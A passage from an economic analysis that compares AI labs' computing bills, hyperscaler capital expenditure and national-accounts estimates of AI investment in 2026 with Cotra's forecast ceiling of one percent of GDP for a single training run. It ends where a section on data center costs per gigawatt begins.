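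Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, but Anthropic won't spend that much in calendar 2026 unless its spending more than doubles in the fourth quarter. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion.

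| Compute bill | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, 2026 (if the fourth quarter matches the third) | $29 billion | 0.09% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | $40 billion | 0.12% |

Even if OpenAI put all $50 billion into one training run, leaving nothing for serving customers or running experiments, the run would cost less than a sixth of the $325 billion ceiling. This comparison is much firmer evidence than a cost estimate for any particular run, because it doesn't require estimating chip-hours or utilization.

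Google owns most of the chips it uses and doesn't publish what its AI lab, Google DeepMind, spends on computing, so its largest possible training run has to be estimated separately. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had computing power equal to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million. At the high end of the estimate, DeepMind could have done a run about 1.5 times as large as OpenAI's largest possible one, still far below the forecast's spending ceiling.

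The bills allow another rough estimate for 2026. OpenAI spent about $9 billion of its $16 billion on research in 2025. Anthropic's split was similar, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. If OpenAI spends the same fraction of its $50 billion on research in 2026, and 9.6% of that goes to final runs, those runs will cost about $2.7 billion in total. The largest run will cost less than that, so its cost could well be close to the $1.8 billion in Cotra's schedule.

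Part of the recent growth in training costs comes from higher prices. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and at the May price a repeat of Grok 4 would cost about $640 million. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter computation came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones (as quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). When chip scarcity raises prices, a run moves closer to the spending ceiling even if it uses no more computation.

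Anthropic's long-term contracts commit it to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computation and infrastructure, in payments that run until 2045. The total is almost three times the forecast's ceiling of 1% of GDP. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, which is about 0.2% of one year's GDP.

### How long until a run costs one percent of GDP

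The calculation that gave 2042 for Cotra's schedule can also start from an actual run, at about $0.5 billion in 2025. With the same 3% growth in GDP, and with the cost of the largest run growing by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years until it reaches the ceiling is:

*t = ln(309 ÷ 0.5) ÷ ln(g ÷ 1.03)*

| Yearly growth in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years after 2025 | Ceiling reached |
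|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41-fold | Cotra's schedule (doubling every two years) | 20.3 | 2045 |
| 2.0-fold | Cottier and colleagues, low end | 9.7 | 2034 |
| 2.4-fold | Cottier and colleagues, best estimate | 7.6 | 2032 |
| 2.9-fold | Cottier and colleagues, high end | 6.2 | 2031 |
| 3.5-fold | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 5.3 | 2030 |

At Cotra's growth rate, spending that starts from $0.5 billion instead of her $1.25 billion reaches the ceiling in 2045 instead of 2042. But if costs keep rising at the rates that Epoch AI and Cottier and colleagues found, spending reaches the ceiling between 2030 and 2035, at least seven years earlier than in Cotra's schedule.

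Undisclosed runs add only modest uncertainty to these dates. If a lab secretly completed a $5 billion run in 2026, three or four times the extrapolated figure, and costs then grew 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would reach the ceiling in late 2030 or early 2031, less than two years earlier than in the table. Secrecy adds more uncertainty to the estimate of the growth rate, because outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs are still growing 3.5-fold a year or slowed down after Grok 4 while labs spent the money on experiments and serving customers.

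There are reasons to doubt that the fast rates can last until 2030. Based on the shares used above, final runs account for about 5% of OpenAI's total spending on computation. A lab with the same proportions that spent 1% of GDP on its final runs would spend nearly 19% of GDP on computation in total. To reach 1% with a smaller total, it would have to use a much larger share of its computing power for one run than OpenAI does now.

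The supply of chips is another constraint. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry's yearly investment, already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, to more than double each year. According to the article, that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

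## Company accounts: capital expenditure from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders know far more about the industry's yearly investment than about the cost of any training run, because the largest buyers of AI chips are listed companies, which have to publish their capital expenditure every quarter. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the American asset manager Vanguard, adds up this spending by year, using analysts' average forecast for 2026. The last column of the table below shows each total as a share of that year's nominal US GDP.

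| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change from the year before | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | 0.55% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | 1.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | +87% | 2.4% |

Capital expenditure passed 1% of GDP in 2025. The cap in Cotra's model applies to the cost of a single training run, not to capital expenditure.

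### The latest figures, company by company

Companies report fourth-quarter spending only after the year ends, so any total for 2026 still includes a forecast. In October 2026 the four largest hyperscalers reported third-quarter spending and updated their guidance, the forecasts they give investors.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion |
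| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $207.4 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter the four companies invested at an annual rate of $830 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. The midpoint of their full-year guidance is $730 billion, or 2.2%. Vanguard's forecast is somewhat higher, probably in part because the table leaves out Oracle.

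Amazon spends the most. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September, and an outflow of $42.4 billion after purchases of property and equipment. Those purchases therefore came to $210.7 billion, up from $115.9 billion a year earlier. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon planned in February to invest $200 billion in 2026 and raised the figure to $220 billion in July. The quarterly figure in the table comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's call with investors. Amazon also told investors to expect a significant increase in spending in 2027.

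In February 2026, Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it has since raised that guidance. It invested $132 billion in the first three quarters. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to meet its current plan. The low end of that range is 23% more than it spent in the third quarter, which was a record. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected $300 billion for 2027, but Alphabet's finance chief put off the details until the next results, so the company hasn't clearly committed to that number.

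Microsoft lowered its capex guidance for calendar 2026 from $190 billion in the spring (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026) to about $170 billion by October (Herrera, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, 2026). Its third-quarter capex also fell short of its own forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply. By her account, Microsoft spent less because it couldn't get the capacity, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how much it was willing to spend.

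Meta raised the bottom of its capital expenditure range to $135 billion from $130 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

### Why totals for the same year differ

Published totals for 2025 capital expenditure range from $359 billion to nearly $500 billion. The lowest comes from Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) and covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware gives $410 billion for the same four companies. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion, including equipment that three of them acquired through finance leases. The highest total comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which counts finance leases and adds Oracle. These totals equal 1.2% to 1.6% of GDP, so capex was above 1% in 2025 whichever total is used.

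A finance lease is a long-term rental that accountants treat as a purchase on credit. Suppose a company takes $10 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease:

- If it counts only cash purchases, its capex doesn't change.
- If it counts leased equipment when the lease begins, as Microsoft does, its capex rises by $10 billion at once.
- If it counts repayments of principal, as Meta does, its capex rises by about $2 billion a year for five years.

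The measures can diverge within a single company. Microsoft's cash purchases grew faster in the third quarter than its capex including finance leases, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Microsoft said this was because it doesn't always pay for equipment in the quarter it receives it, and because finance leases made up a smaller part of the total.

None of these methods counts leases that companies have signed but that haven't begun. In February 2026, the rating agency Moody's counted about $662 billion of such data center leases, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers' AI Spend* (2026). That exceeds all the debt on the same companies' balance sheets. The payments will be spread over many years, so the total can't be added to one year's capex, but capex still understates what the companies have promised to pay.

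Another difference comes from fiscal years, which end in June at Microsoft and in May at Oracle. Microsoft's results for July to September 2026 therefore appear in *FY27 Q1*, its release for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 began and ended half a year before calendar 2026, so if spending grows by 70% a year, the fiscal-year figure is nearly a quarter smaller than the calendar-year figure.

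The total for a year still in progress also depends on when it was estimated. In November 2025, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast that five companies would invest about $602 billion in 2026. By February, guidance from just four of them totaled around $650 billion, and by the spring it had risen to $725 billion.

Epoch AI avoids most of these problems by using regulatory filings instead of companies' announcements. American companies attach a standard, machine-readable label to each number they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Epoch AI uses these labels to add the cash that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle each paid for property, plant and equipment in a quarter to the value of the assets they newly obtained through finance leases. If a company doesn't use the same labels, Epoch AI takes the closest ones. It then fits an exponential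 curve to the data after the second quarter of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The curve rises by about 70% a year and gives $770 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 was close to the $156.1 billion the companies spent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For the third quarter, the curve gives about $202 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported $207 billion even without Oracle, so spending seems to have moved ahead of the trend, although Meta's figure treats leases differently from Epoch AI's. If the curve is extended backwards, annualized capex exceeds 1% of GDP from about the last quarter of 2024.

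### How much of it is AI

The companies don't report AI spending separately, so every figure for AI's share of their capital expenditure is an estimate. Their descriptions of the spending are also vague. According to SiliconANGLE, Alphabet's finance chief said that most of the 2026 budget would go to computing for Google DeepMind and to meeting demand from cloud customers, but some of those customers want computing for uses other than AI.

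AI's share of capital spending is hardest to estimate for Amazon, which also buys robots and satellites and runs a retail business. Amazon attributed the $94.8 billion rise in its yearly purchases primarily to AI. If the entire rise went to AI and none of the previous year's spending did, AI's share would be 45%. The real share is probably higher, since Amazon was already buying AI chips a year earlier.

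The type of equipment companies buy also suggests how much of their capex goes to AI. About 75% of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 财联社. A year earlier, the share was half. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that AI-related purchases drove a recent $68 billion addition to Microsoft's physical assets. Across the American hyperscalers, about 60% of capex in the third quarter of 2025 went to servers and the other 40% to data centers and networking, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025). Neither short-lived assets nor servers match AI spending exactly, because some servers run websites and databases, and AI chips also need buildings and networks.

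Subtracting what the companies would have spent without the boom gives another estimate of AI's share. If ordinary spending had stayed at its 2023 level of $154 billion, AI would account for the other $623 billion of Vanguard's 2026 total, or 80%. If ordinary spending had kept growing by 17% a year, its average from 2020 to 2023, it would have reached about $245 billion, leaving $532 billion for AI, or 68%. If AI makes up 60% of Amazon's capex and 90% of Alphabet's, Microsoft's and Meta's, it accounts for a similar share, 81%, of the four companies' combined guidance.

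If AI's share is 70% to 80%, AI capex comes to 1.7% to 1.9% of GDP in 2026. The same subtraction leaves $206 billion to $262 billion for AI in 2025, or 0.7% to 0.8% of GDP, which casts doubt on 2025 as the year AI capex passed 1%. AI would have needed 74% of that year's capex to pass 1%. That is possible if companies cut spending on ordinary servers to make room for AI, but 2026 is the safer date for AI alone.

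Some of the 2026 increase comes from higher prices. When Microsoft's guidance was $190 billion, Hood attributed $25 billion of it, or 13%, to the rising cost of memory chips and other components. Meta gave similar reasons for raising its guidance by $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. If higher prices also made up 13% of Vanguard's total, they would account for about $100 billion, more than a quarter of the rise since 2025. Without that $100 billion, capex would grow by 62% in 2026 instead of 87%. This is a rough guess, because the other companies may have bought on better terms than Microsoft.

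### Spending outside the four largest companies

*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI division that develops Grok, to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The six companies were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or 3% of GDP. Subtracting the $830 billion for the original four leaves roughly $170 billion a year for Oracle and SpaceX. This figure is imprecise because the trillion is a round number and Klein may count leases differently.

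This sum already includes at least part of the cost of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI set up with Oracle and other partners, because that part appears in Oracle's accounts. The research firm Dell'Oro said in late 2025 that Oracle was on track to double its data center capex that year as it expanded capacity for Stargate, according to Converge Digest. Klein's total leaves out CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them to others.

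It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are starting to invest in their own computing power. Klein reports that Anthropic told investors in its share offering prospectus that it was developing its own data center infrastructure. It leases the buildings and buys some of the equipment directly, and it expects its capital expenditure to increase significantly.

An AI lab's own chip purchases add to the industry's total capital expenditure, but the rent it pays for cloud computing usually doesn't. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Much of that money will pay for the use of equipment that Amazon has already counted or will count in its own capital expenditure.

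Adding OpenAI's planned $50 billion computing bill for 2026 and about $29 billion for Anthropic to Vanguard's $777 billion would raise the total to $856 billion, or from 2.4% to 2.6% of GDP. Apart from electricity, staff and profit for the machines' owners, nearly all of the extra $79 billion would pay for machines that the capex figures for this year or earlier years already include.

Hyperscalers also rent from other companies, as Microsoft's late deliveries show. If Microsoft takes CoreWeave's chips on a finance lease, a total that includes both finance leases and CoreWeave's purchases can count those chips twice.

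### Growth compared with the model

Growing at 70% a year, capex doubles about every 16 months. Willingness to spend in Cotra's model doubles every two years, or grows by 41% a year. Her figures exclude inflation, so the fair comparison is with capex growth after inflation, which is about 65% a year.

The gap between capex growth and the model's rate depends on the starting year. In Vanguard's series, capex rises from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, which is an eightfold increase, or one doubling every two years. This matches the model's rate, but only by coincidence, because Cotra's rate starts in 2025 and describes spending on a single training run. Still, growth was slower before 2023, which is a reason not to treat 70% as the industry's normal pace.

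If capex kept growing by 70% a year, it would pass 10% of GDP in 2029, but analysts expect it to slow long before then. The average forecast in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030, or roughly 3% of GDP. S&P Global's Visible Alpha has a slightly higher figure of $1.2 trillion for 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). If these forecasts are right, the industry's total investment will level off at about three times the percentage of GDP that Cotra allowed for one training run.

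Capex is a poor substitute for the cost of the largest training run, even for tracking growth alone. The estimated cost of the largest known run rose from $40 million for GPT-4, or 0.03% of hyperscaler capex in 2023, to $490 million for Grok 4, or 0.12% of hyperscaler capex in 2025. Its share of capex more than quadrupled in two years, so a forecaster who used capex to track the cost would have missed most of its growth.

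The ceiling limits one actor's spending, so the closest comparison in company accounts is a single company's capex. Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 is 0.7% of GDP, so no hyperscaler has reached 1%. If GDP grows by 5% in 2027, Alphabet's expected $300 billion would be 0.9%, and a company would need about $340 billion to reach 1%. Amazon would reach that with a 55% increase, and its purchases grew by 82% in the year to September 2026. A single company's capex could therefore pass 1% of GDP in 2027 or 2028. For one training run to pass 1%, the company would have to spend the equivalent of its entire capex on computation for one model.

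## National accounts: how the choice of numerator and denominator changes the share

Defensible calculations of AI spending as a share of GDP for 2026 range from under 0.1% to over 3%. The results differ mainly because of economists' choices, rather than bad data, about whose spending to count, how much of it to attribute to AI, where the equipment must be located, and which economy's GDP to divide by.

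### Four published estimates

The simplest method is to divide the hyperscalers' capex by US GDP. Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, does this in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. He gets 0.3% for 2019, 0.6% for 2023, 1.4% for 2025 and, using analysts' forecasts, about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029.

Capex figures are easy to obtain, but they don't correspond to any category in the national accounts. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) describe capex as "one of the main demand-side proxies" for AI infrastructure and warn of problems with attribution and scope. For example, capex includes data centers that American companies build abroad, as well as land, which GDP leaves out because it isn't produced.

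Klein instead uses the official GDP statistics, in which BEA divides business investment by type of asset. He adds up investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells, which are the buildings without the machines. In the third quarter of 2026 these came to 2.5% of GDP, or about $825 billion at an annual rate, compared with an average of 1.3% for 2009 to 2024. His figure covers every business in the country, so it includes a bank's office computers and a phone company's switches, but not a server that Microsoft installs in Sweden.

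Klein used BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which put real growth in the quarter at 3.4%. BEA has since raised that figure to 4.3%. It also raised its estimate of AI-related investment, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), so Klein's share might now be slightly higher.

Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* also relies on official statistics where it can, but tries to isolate AI. It covers three kinds of investment inside the US:

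- **Computers and related equipment.** Epoch AI projects the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP to the present and attributes any spending above that line to AI.
- **Data center construction.** The Census Bureau publishes this every month.
- **Networking equipment.** BEA's series mixes data center switches with ordinary telecoms equipment, so Epoch AI makes its own estimate.

The networking estimate starts with the revenue of Arista, a network switch maker with 19% of the world market. These figures imply that data centers were buying about $36 billion of Ethernet switches a year in late 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that to the US and adds a smaller amount for InfiniBand, a competing technology from Nvidia. The estimate depends on many assumptions, but US spending on Ethernet switches is less than 0.1% of GDP, so even a large error would hardly change the total.

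According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, total spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The original 0.7% was presumably mostly ordinary purchases, since spending above trend would have started near zero. If so, AI accounts for about half of the 1.4%.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts with hyperscaler capex, which it puts at $794 billion for 2026. The bank's economists subtract what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, because its analysts think nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. They then add AI spending by other listed American and foreign companies, and the capex of the main private AI companies, which they collect from media reports. Where possible, they exclude finance leases to avoid double counting.

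This gives $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9% of world GDP. Goldman's economists use the announced locations of data center projects to assign $581 billion of it to the US, or 1.8% of US GDP.

Vanguard's figures imply that the hyperscalers invested about $160 billion in 2022, and subtracting that leaves about $635 billion. More than a third of the $1 trillion therefore comes from companies that the usual hyperscaler total leaves out.

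Goldman Sachs checked its totals in two other ways. One compares the profits of companies that supply the AI buildout with what forecasters expected in 2022. The other uses official investment data for the US and trade data for the rest of the world. Both give about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the US. The agreement is reassuring, but all three methods attribute growth beyond an earlier baseline to AI, so an error in that assumption would affect all of them.

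### What to put in the numerator

The result can depend entirely on whether the measure counts total spending or only spending above an earlier level. Klein's measure averaged 1.3% of GDP from 2009 to 2024, so it was above 1% long before the AI boom. American businesses also bought many computers and phone networks in those years. Subtracting that average from the latest figure of 2.5% leaves 1.2%, which better indicates how much the boom has added.

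Doing the same with Epoch AI's figures leaves only 0.7%. Those figures are two quarters older, and growth of 70% a year over that period would raise the share to about 0.9%. Telecoms equipment may account for some of the remaining difference, since Klein counts all of it and Epoch AI counts only the part that goes into data centers.

Subtracting a baseline can also overstate or understate AI spending. Epoch AI notes that some of the above-trend spending may have nothing to do with data centers. But companies may have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, in which case AI spending is higher than the amount above trend. To check this, Epoch AI compared the growth in computer investment since mid-2023 with American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers. All three rose closely together, so it is unlikely that much of the growth came from office computers.

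Goldman's baseline assumes that the hyperscalers would have spent the same dollar amount on ordinary computing in 2026 as in 2022, even though the economy and their businesses grew. If their ordinary spending had instead doubled, the $1 trillion figure would fall by about $160 billion, to below 0.8% of world GDP.

Where the spending takes place affects the share about as much as how AI is defined. Epoch AI estimates that 70% of hyperscaler capex is in the US. Applying that percentage to Vanguard's forecast of $777 billion for 2026 gives $544 billion, or 1.7% of US GDP instead of 2.4%. Goldman estimates that 58% of the world's AI investment takes place in the US. Its percentage is lower because it also counts Asian companies and assumes that the major Chinese and Korean ones invest outside the US.

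The narrowest numerator is spending on data center buildings. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* puts this at just over $2.4 billion for January 2026, nearly three times the monthly level of late 2022. At that rate, a year's spending would be $29 billion, or 0.09% of GDP. A chart of data center construction can show rapid growth while leaving out most of the spending, because the servers cost far more than the buildings.

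At the other extreme, some economists include software. The economics newsletter Apricitas added it to data centers and computers and got more than $1 trillion a year, about 3.5% of US GDP. Software made up about $750 billion of that total, nearly three times as much as computers. GDP was only about $29 trillion at the time, so the estimate predates the 2026 figures.

Some of that software is certainly AI. But Klein finds that business investment in software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace, while investment in computers has risen far above its trend. On that evidence, including all software mostly adds spending companies would have done anyway. It also moves the measure further from Cotra's model.

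A useful measure of AI investment has to include chips, but Goldman's economists think that official business investment data undercount them, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). This may be one reason Klein's measure is only about $400 billion above its earlier average, while Goldman puts American AI investment at $581 billion.

The share also depends on the date, because spending is growing so fast. In November 2026, Goldman forecast that AI-related spending on hardware and intellectual property would exceed $900 billion at an annual rate by the end of the year, according to Reuters. That is about 2.7% of GDP, 50% above the bank's 1.8% for the whole of 2026. At 70% growth, the rate at the end of a year is about 30% above the year's average, which would turn $581 billion into $757 billion. Goldman has also raised its year-end forecast,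 which was $800 billion in the summer, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. For the end of 2027, it now expects $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4% of US GDP.

### Which economy to divide by

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, which it described as 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of gross world product.

Goldman's figures imply a world economy of about $110 trillion, roughly 3.4 times the size of the US economy. One percent of world GDP is therefore $1.1 trillion, compared with $325 billion for one percent of US GDP. Goldman's latest estimate of worldwide AI investment in 2026 is also $1.1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). AI investment is therefore about 1% of world GDP, though rounding in either number could put it slightly above or below that. The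 $1.8 trillion projected for 2027 would be clearly above 1%.

Goldman's August forecast also put the world share at 1.3% in 2027, the first year above 1%, and at 1.4% in 2028. The corresponding US shares were 2.5% and 2.8%. So if Cotra had used world output, as she considered doing, and applied the ceiling to total investment, the industry would be reaching the ceiling now instead of having reached it a year or two ago.

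A third option is to divide by the combined GDP of the countries where the companies build. This would match the hyperscalers' spending with the economies that supply the land, power and construction workers. If those countries produce 60% to 80% of the world's output, the hyperscalers' $777 billion is between 0.9% and 1.2% of the countries' combined GDP. But it is hard to decide which countries to include. A single data center in Chile would add all of Chile's output to the denominator, so investing more could lower the share.

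For most purposes, the numerator and denominator should cover the same territory, but Slok's ratio divides worldwide capex by the output of one country. Goldman estimates that the usual hyperscaler total overstates AI investment in the US by about $200 billion. This mismatch is a serious flaw if the ratio is meant to measure the share of US output devoted to AI. It matters less for a comparison with Cotra's ceiling, which applies wherever the computers are.

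### Why the share is not a contribution to growth

AI investment can be 2% of GDP and add almost nothing to GDP growth, partly because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $7 billion, so GDP rises by $3 billion.

If the company builds an identical data center the next year, investment and imports stay where they were. The company is still investing $10 billion a year, but it adds nothing to growth, which depends on the change in spending:

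*contribution to growth ≈ (rise in AI investment − rise in AI imports) ÷ last year's GDP*

On Goldman's figures, American AI investment rises from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027. If GDP grows by 5% in 2027, that is an increase of about $270 billion, or 0.8% of 2026 GDP. If three-quarters of the additional equipment and construction came from abroad, subtracting those imports would leave only 0.2% of 2026 GDP.

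Goldman forecasts the same figure for 2027, according to Reuters, although the bank adjusts for inflation and the import share here is only an assumption. Goldman also gives a higher figure, 0.6 points, that includes the chips missing from the investment statistics. If statisticians count a chip as an import but not as an investment, they subtract its value without having added it, and GDP comes out too low.

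| Year | Contribution to measured US growth | With missing chips included |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "basically zero" | – |
| 2026 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 2027 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

Gizmodo quotes the first figure from an interview with Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist. Advisor Perspectives reports both figures for 2026 and describes the higher one as being on a "true" basis, which appears to mean the same adjustment for chips. Goldman Sachs' own *Investment Strategy* gives the 0.1 points.

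Other economists have published far higher estimates. Gizmodo cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to AI-related investment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports Slok's estimate that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to recent growth.

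Most of the disagreement is probably about imports. If a calculation counts all the investment without subtracting imported equipment, its figure for AI's contribution includes growth that took place in Taiwan or South Korea. Another problem is that percentages like Furman's depend on how fast the rest of the economy grows. BEA puts real growth at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. The same 1.3-point contribution would be 59% of growth in the second quarter and 30% in the third.

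The latest official data support a low estimate of AI's contribution to growth. Menzie Chinn calculated on Econbrowser that computer and software investment added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. His investment figure includes ordinary software and his import figure includes ordinary computers, so this isn't an exact measure of AI. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes Goldman's estimate of zero for 2025 and argues that AI has been a major contributor to growth.

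These accounting choices don't change how much companies spend. Amazon pays the same for a server whether it comes from Texas or Taiwan, and Cotra's ceiling concerns what the buyer pays. AI investment's contribution to GDP growth, whether 0.1 points or 92%, therefore doesn't show whether that investment is small or has reached a limit.

Whether AI spending displaces other activity is more relevant to a spending limit. If AI spending were as high as the economy could support, other businesses would struggle to raise money and hire workers. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports an analysis by Goldman economists Rindels and Mericle, who found some signs of this. Profit margins on data center construction are more than twice those on other projects, which draws builders away from the other projects. But they found that the hyperscalers' borrowing had raised other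 companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. This is partly because foreign factories make most of the equipment, so the boom strains the American economy less than its share of GDP suggests.

### The shares for 2026

The table applies these choices of numerator and denominator to a single year, using $32.5 trillion for US GDP and about $110 trillion for world GDP. The shares from Klein and Epoch AI are exceptions because they refer to one quarter.

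| Numerator | Denominator | Share | Above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, extrapolated from Grok 4 ($1.2–1.7 billion) | US GDP | 0.004–0.005% | No |
| Data center buildings in the US, at the January rate from Our World in Data ($29 billion) | US GDP | 0.09% | No |
| Amazon's capex for all purposes ($220 billion) | US GDP | 0.7% | No |
| Rise in US computing infrastructure, from Epoch AI (first quarter) | US GDP | 0.7% | No |
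| Hyperscaler capex, from Vanguard ($777 billion) | World GDP | 0.7% | No |
| Worldwide AI investment, from Goldman Sachs ($1.0–1.1 trillion) | World GDP | 0.9–1.0% | Borderline |
| US computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells above their 2009–2024 average, from Klein (third quarter) | US GDP | 1.2% | Yes |
| All US computing infrastructure, from Epoch AI (first quarter) | US GDP | 1.4% | Yes |
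| AI investment inside the US, from Goldman Sachs ($581 billion) | US GDP | 1.8% | Yes |
| Hyperscaler capex, from Vanguard ($777 billion) | US GDP | 2.4% | Yes |
| All US computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells, from Klein (third quarter) | US GDP | 2.5% | Yes |
| Worldwide AI investment, from Goldman Sachs ($1.0–1.1 trillion) | US GDP | 3.1–3.4% | Yes |

Only the training run in the first row matches the quantity in Cotra's model. Amazon's capex is the closest of the investment figures because it is one company's spending, but it pays for much more than training one model.

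Goldman's 1.8% is the best figure to use if the ceiling is read as a limit on what a whole country will devote to AI. It excludes most ordinary computing, includes the chips, and covers the same territory as its denominator. But it combines many companies' projects, and the largest training run, at its extrapolated cost, accounts for only 0.2% to 0.3% of the $581 billion.

Cotra derived her ceiling from a megaproject that would cost 5% of one year's GDP in total. Goldman Sachs estimates that worldwide AI investment from 2022 through the end of 2026 will total $1.8 trillion, or 5.5% of US GDP for 2026. That is about as much as she thought a single project might eventually cost, but it covers all the AI companies in the world. If 58% of the money went to the US, as in 2026, the US part is 3.2% of GDP, well below the 5% for her megaproject.

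## Data center costs: what a gigawatt campus costs and how large a one percent training run would be

Most of the money in these totals goes into data centers, which are easier to price than training runs. Builders measure a data center's size in electric power. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. With a cost per gigawatt, we can work out how much hardware a training run at Cotra's ceiling would occupy.

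### The cost of a gigawatt

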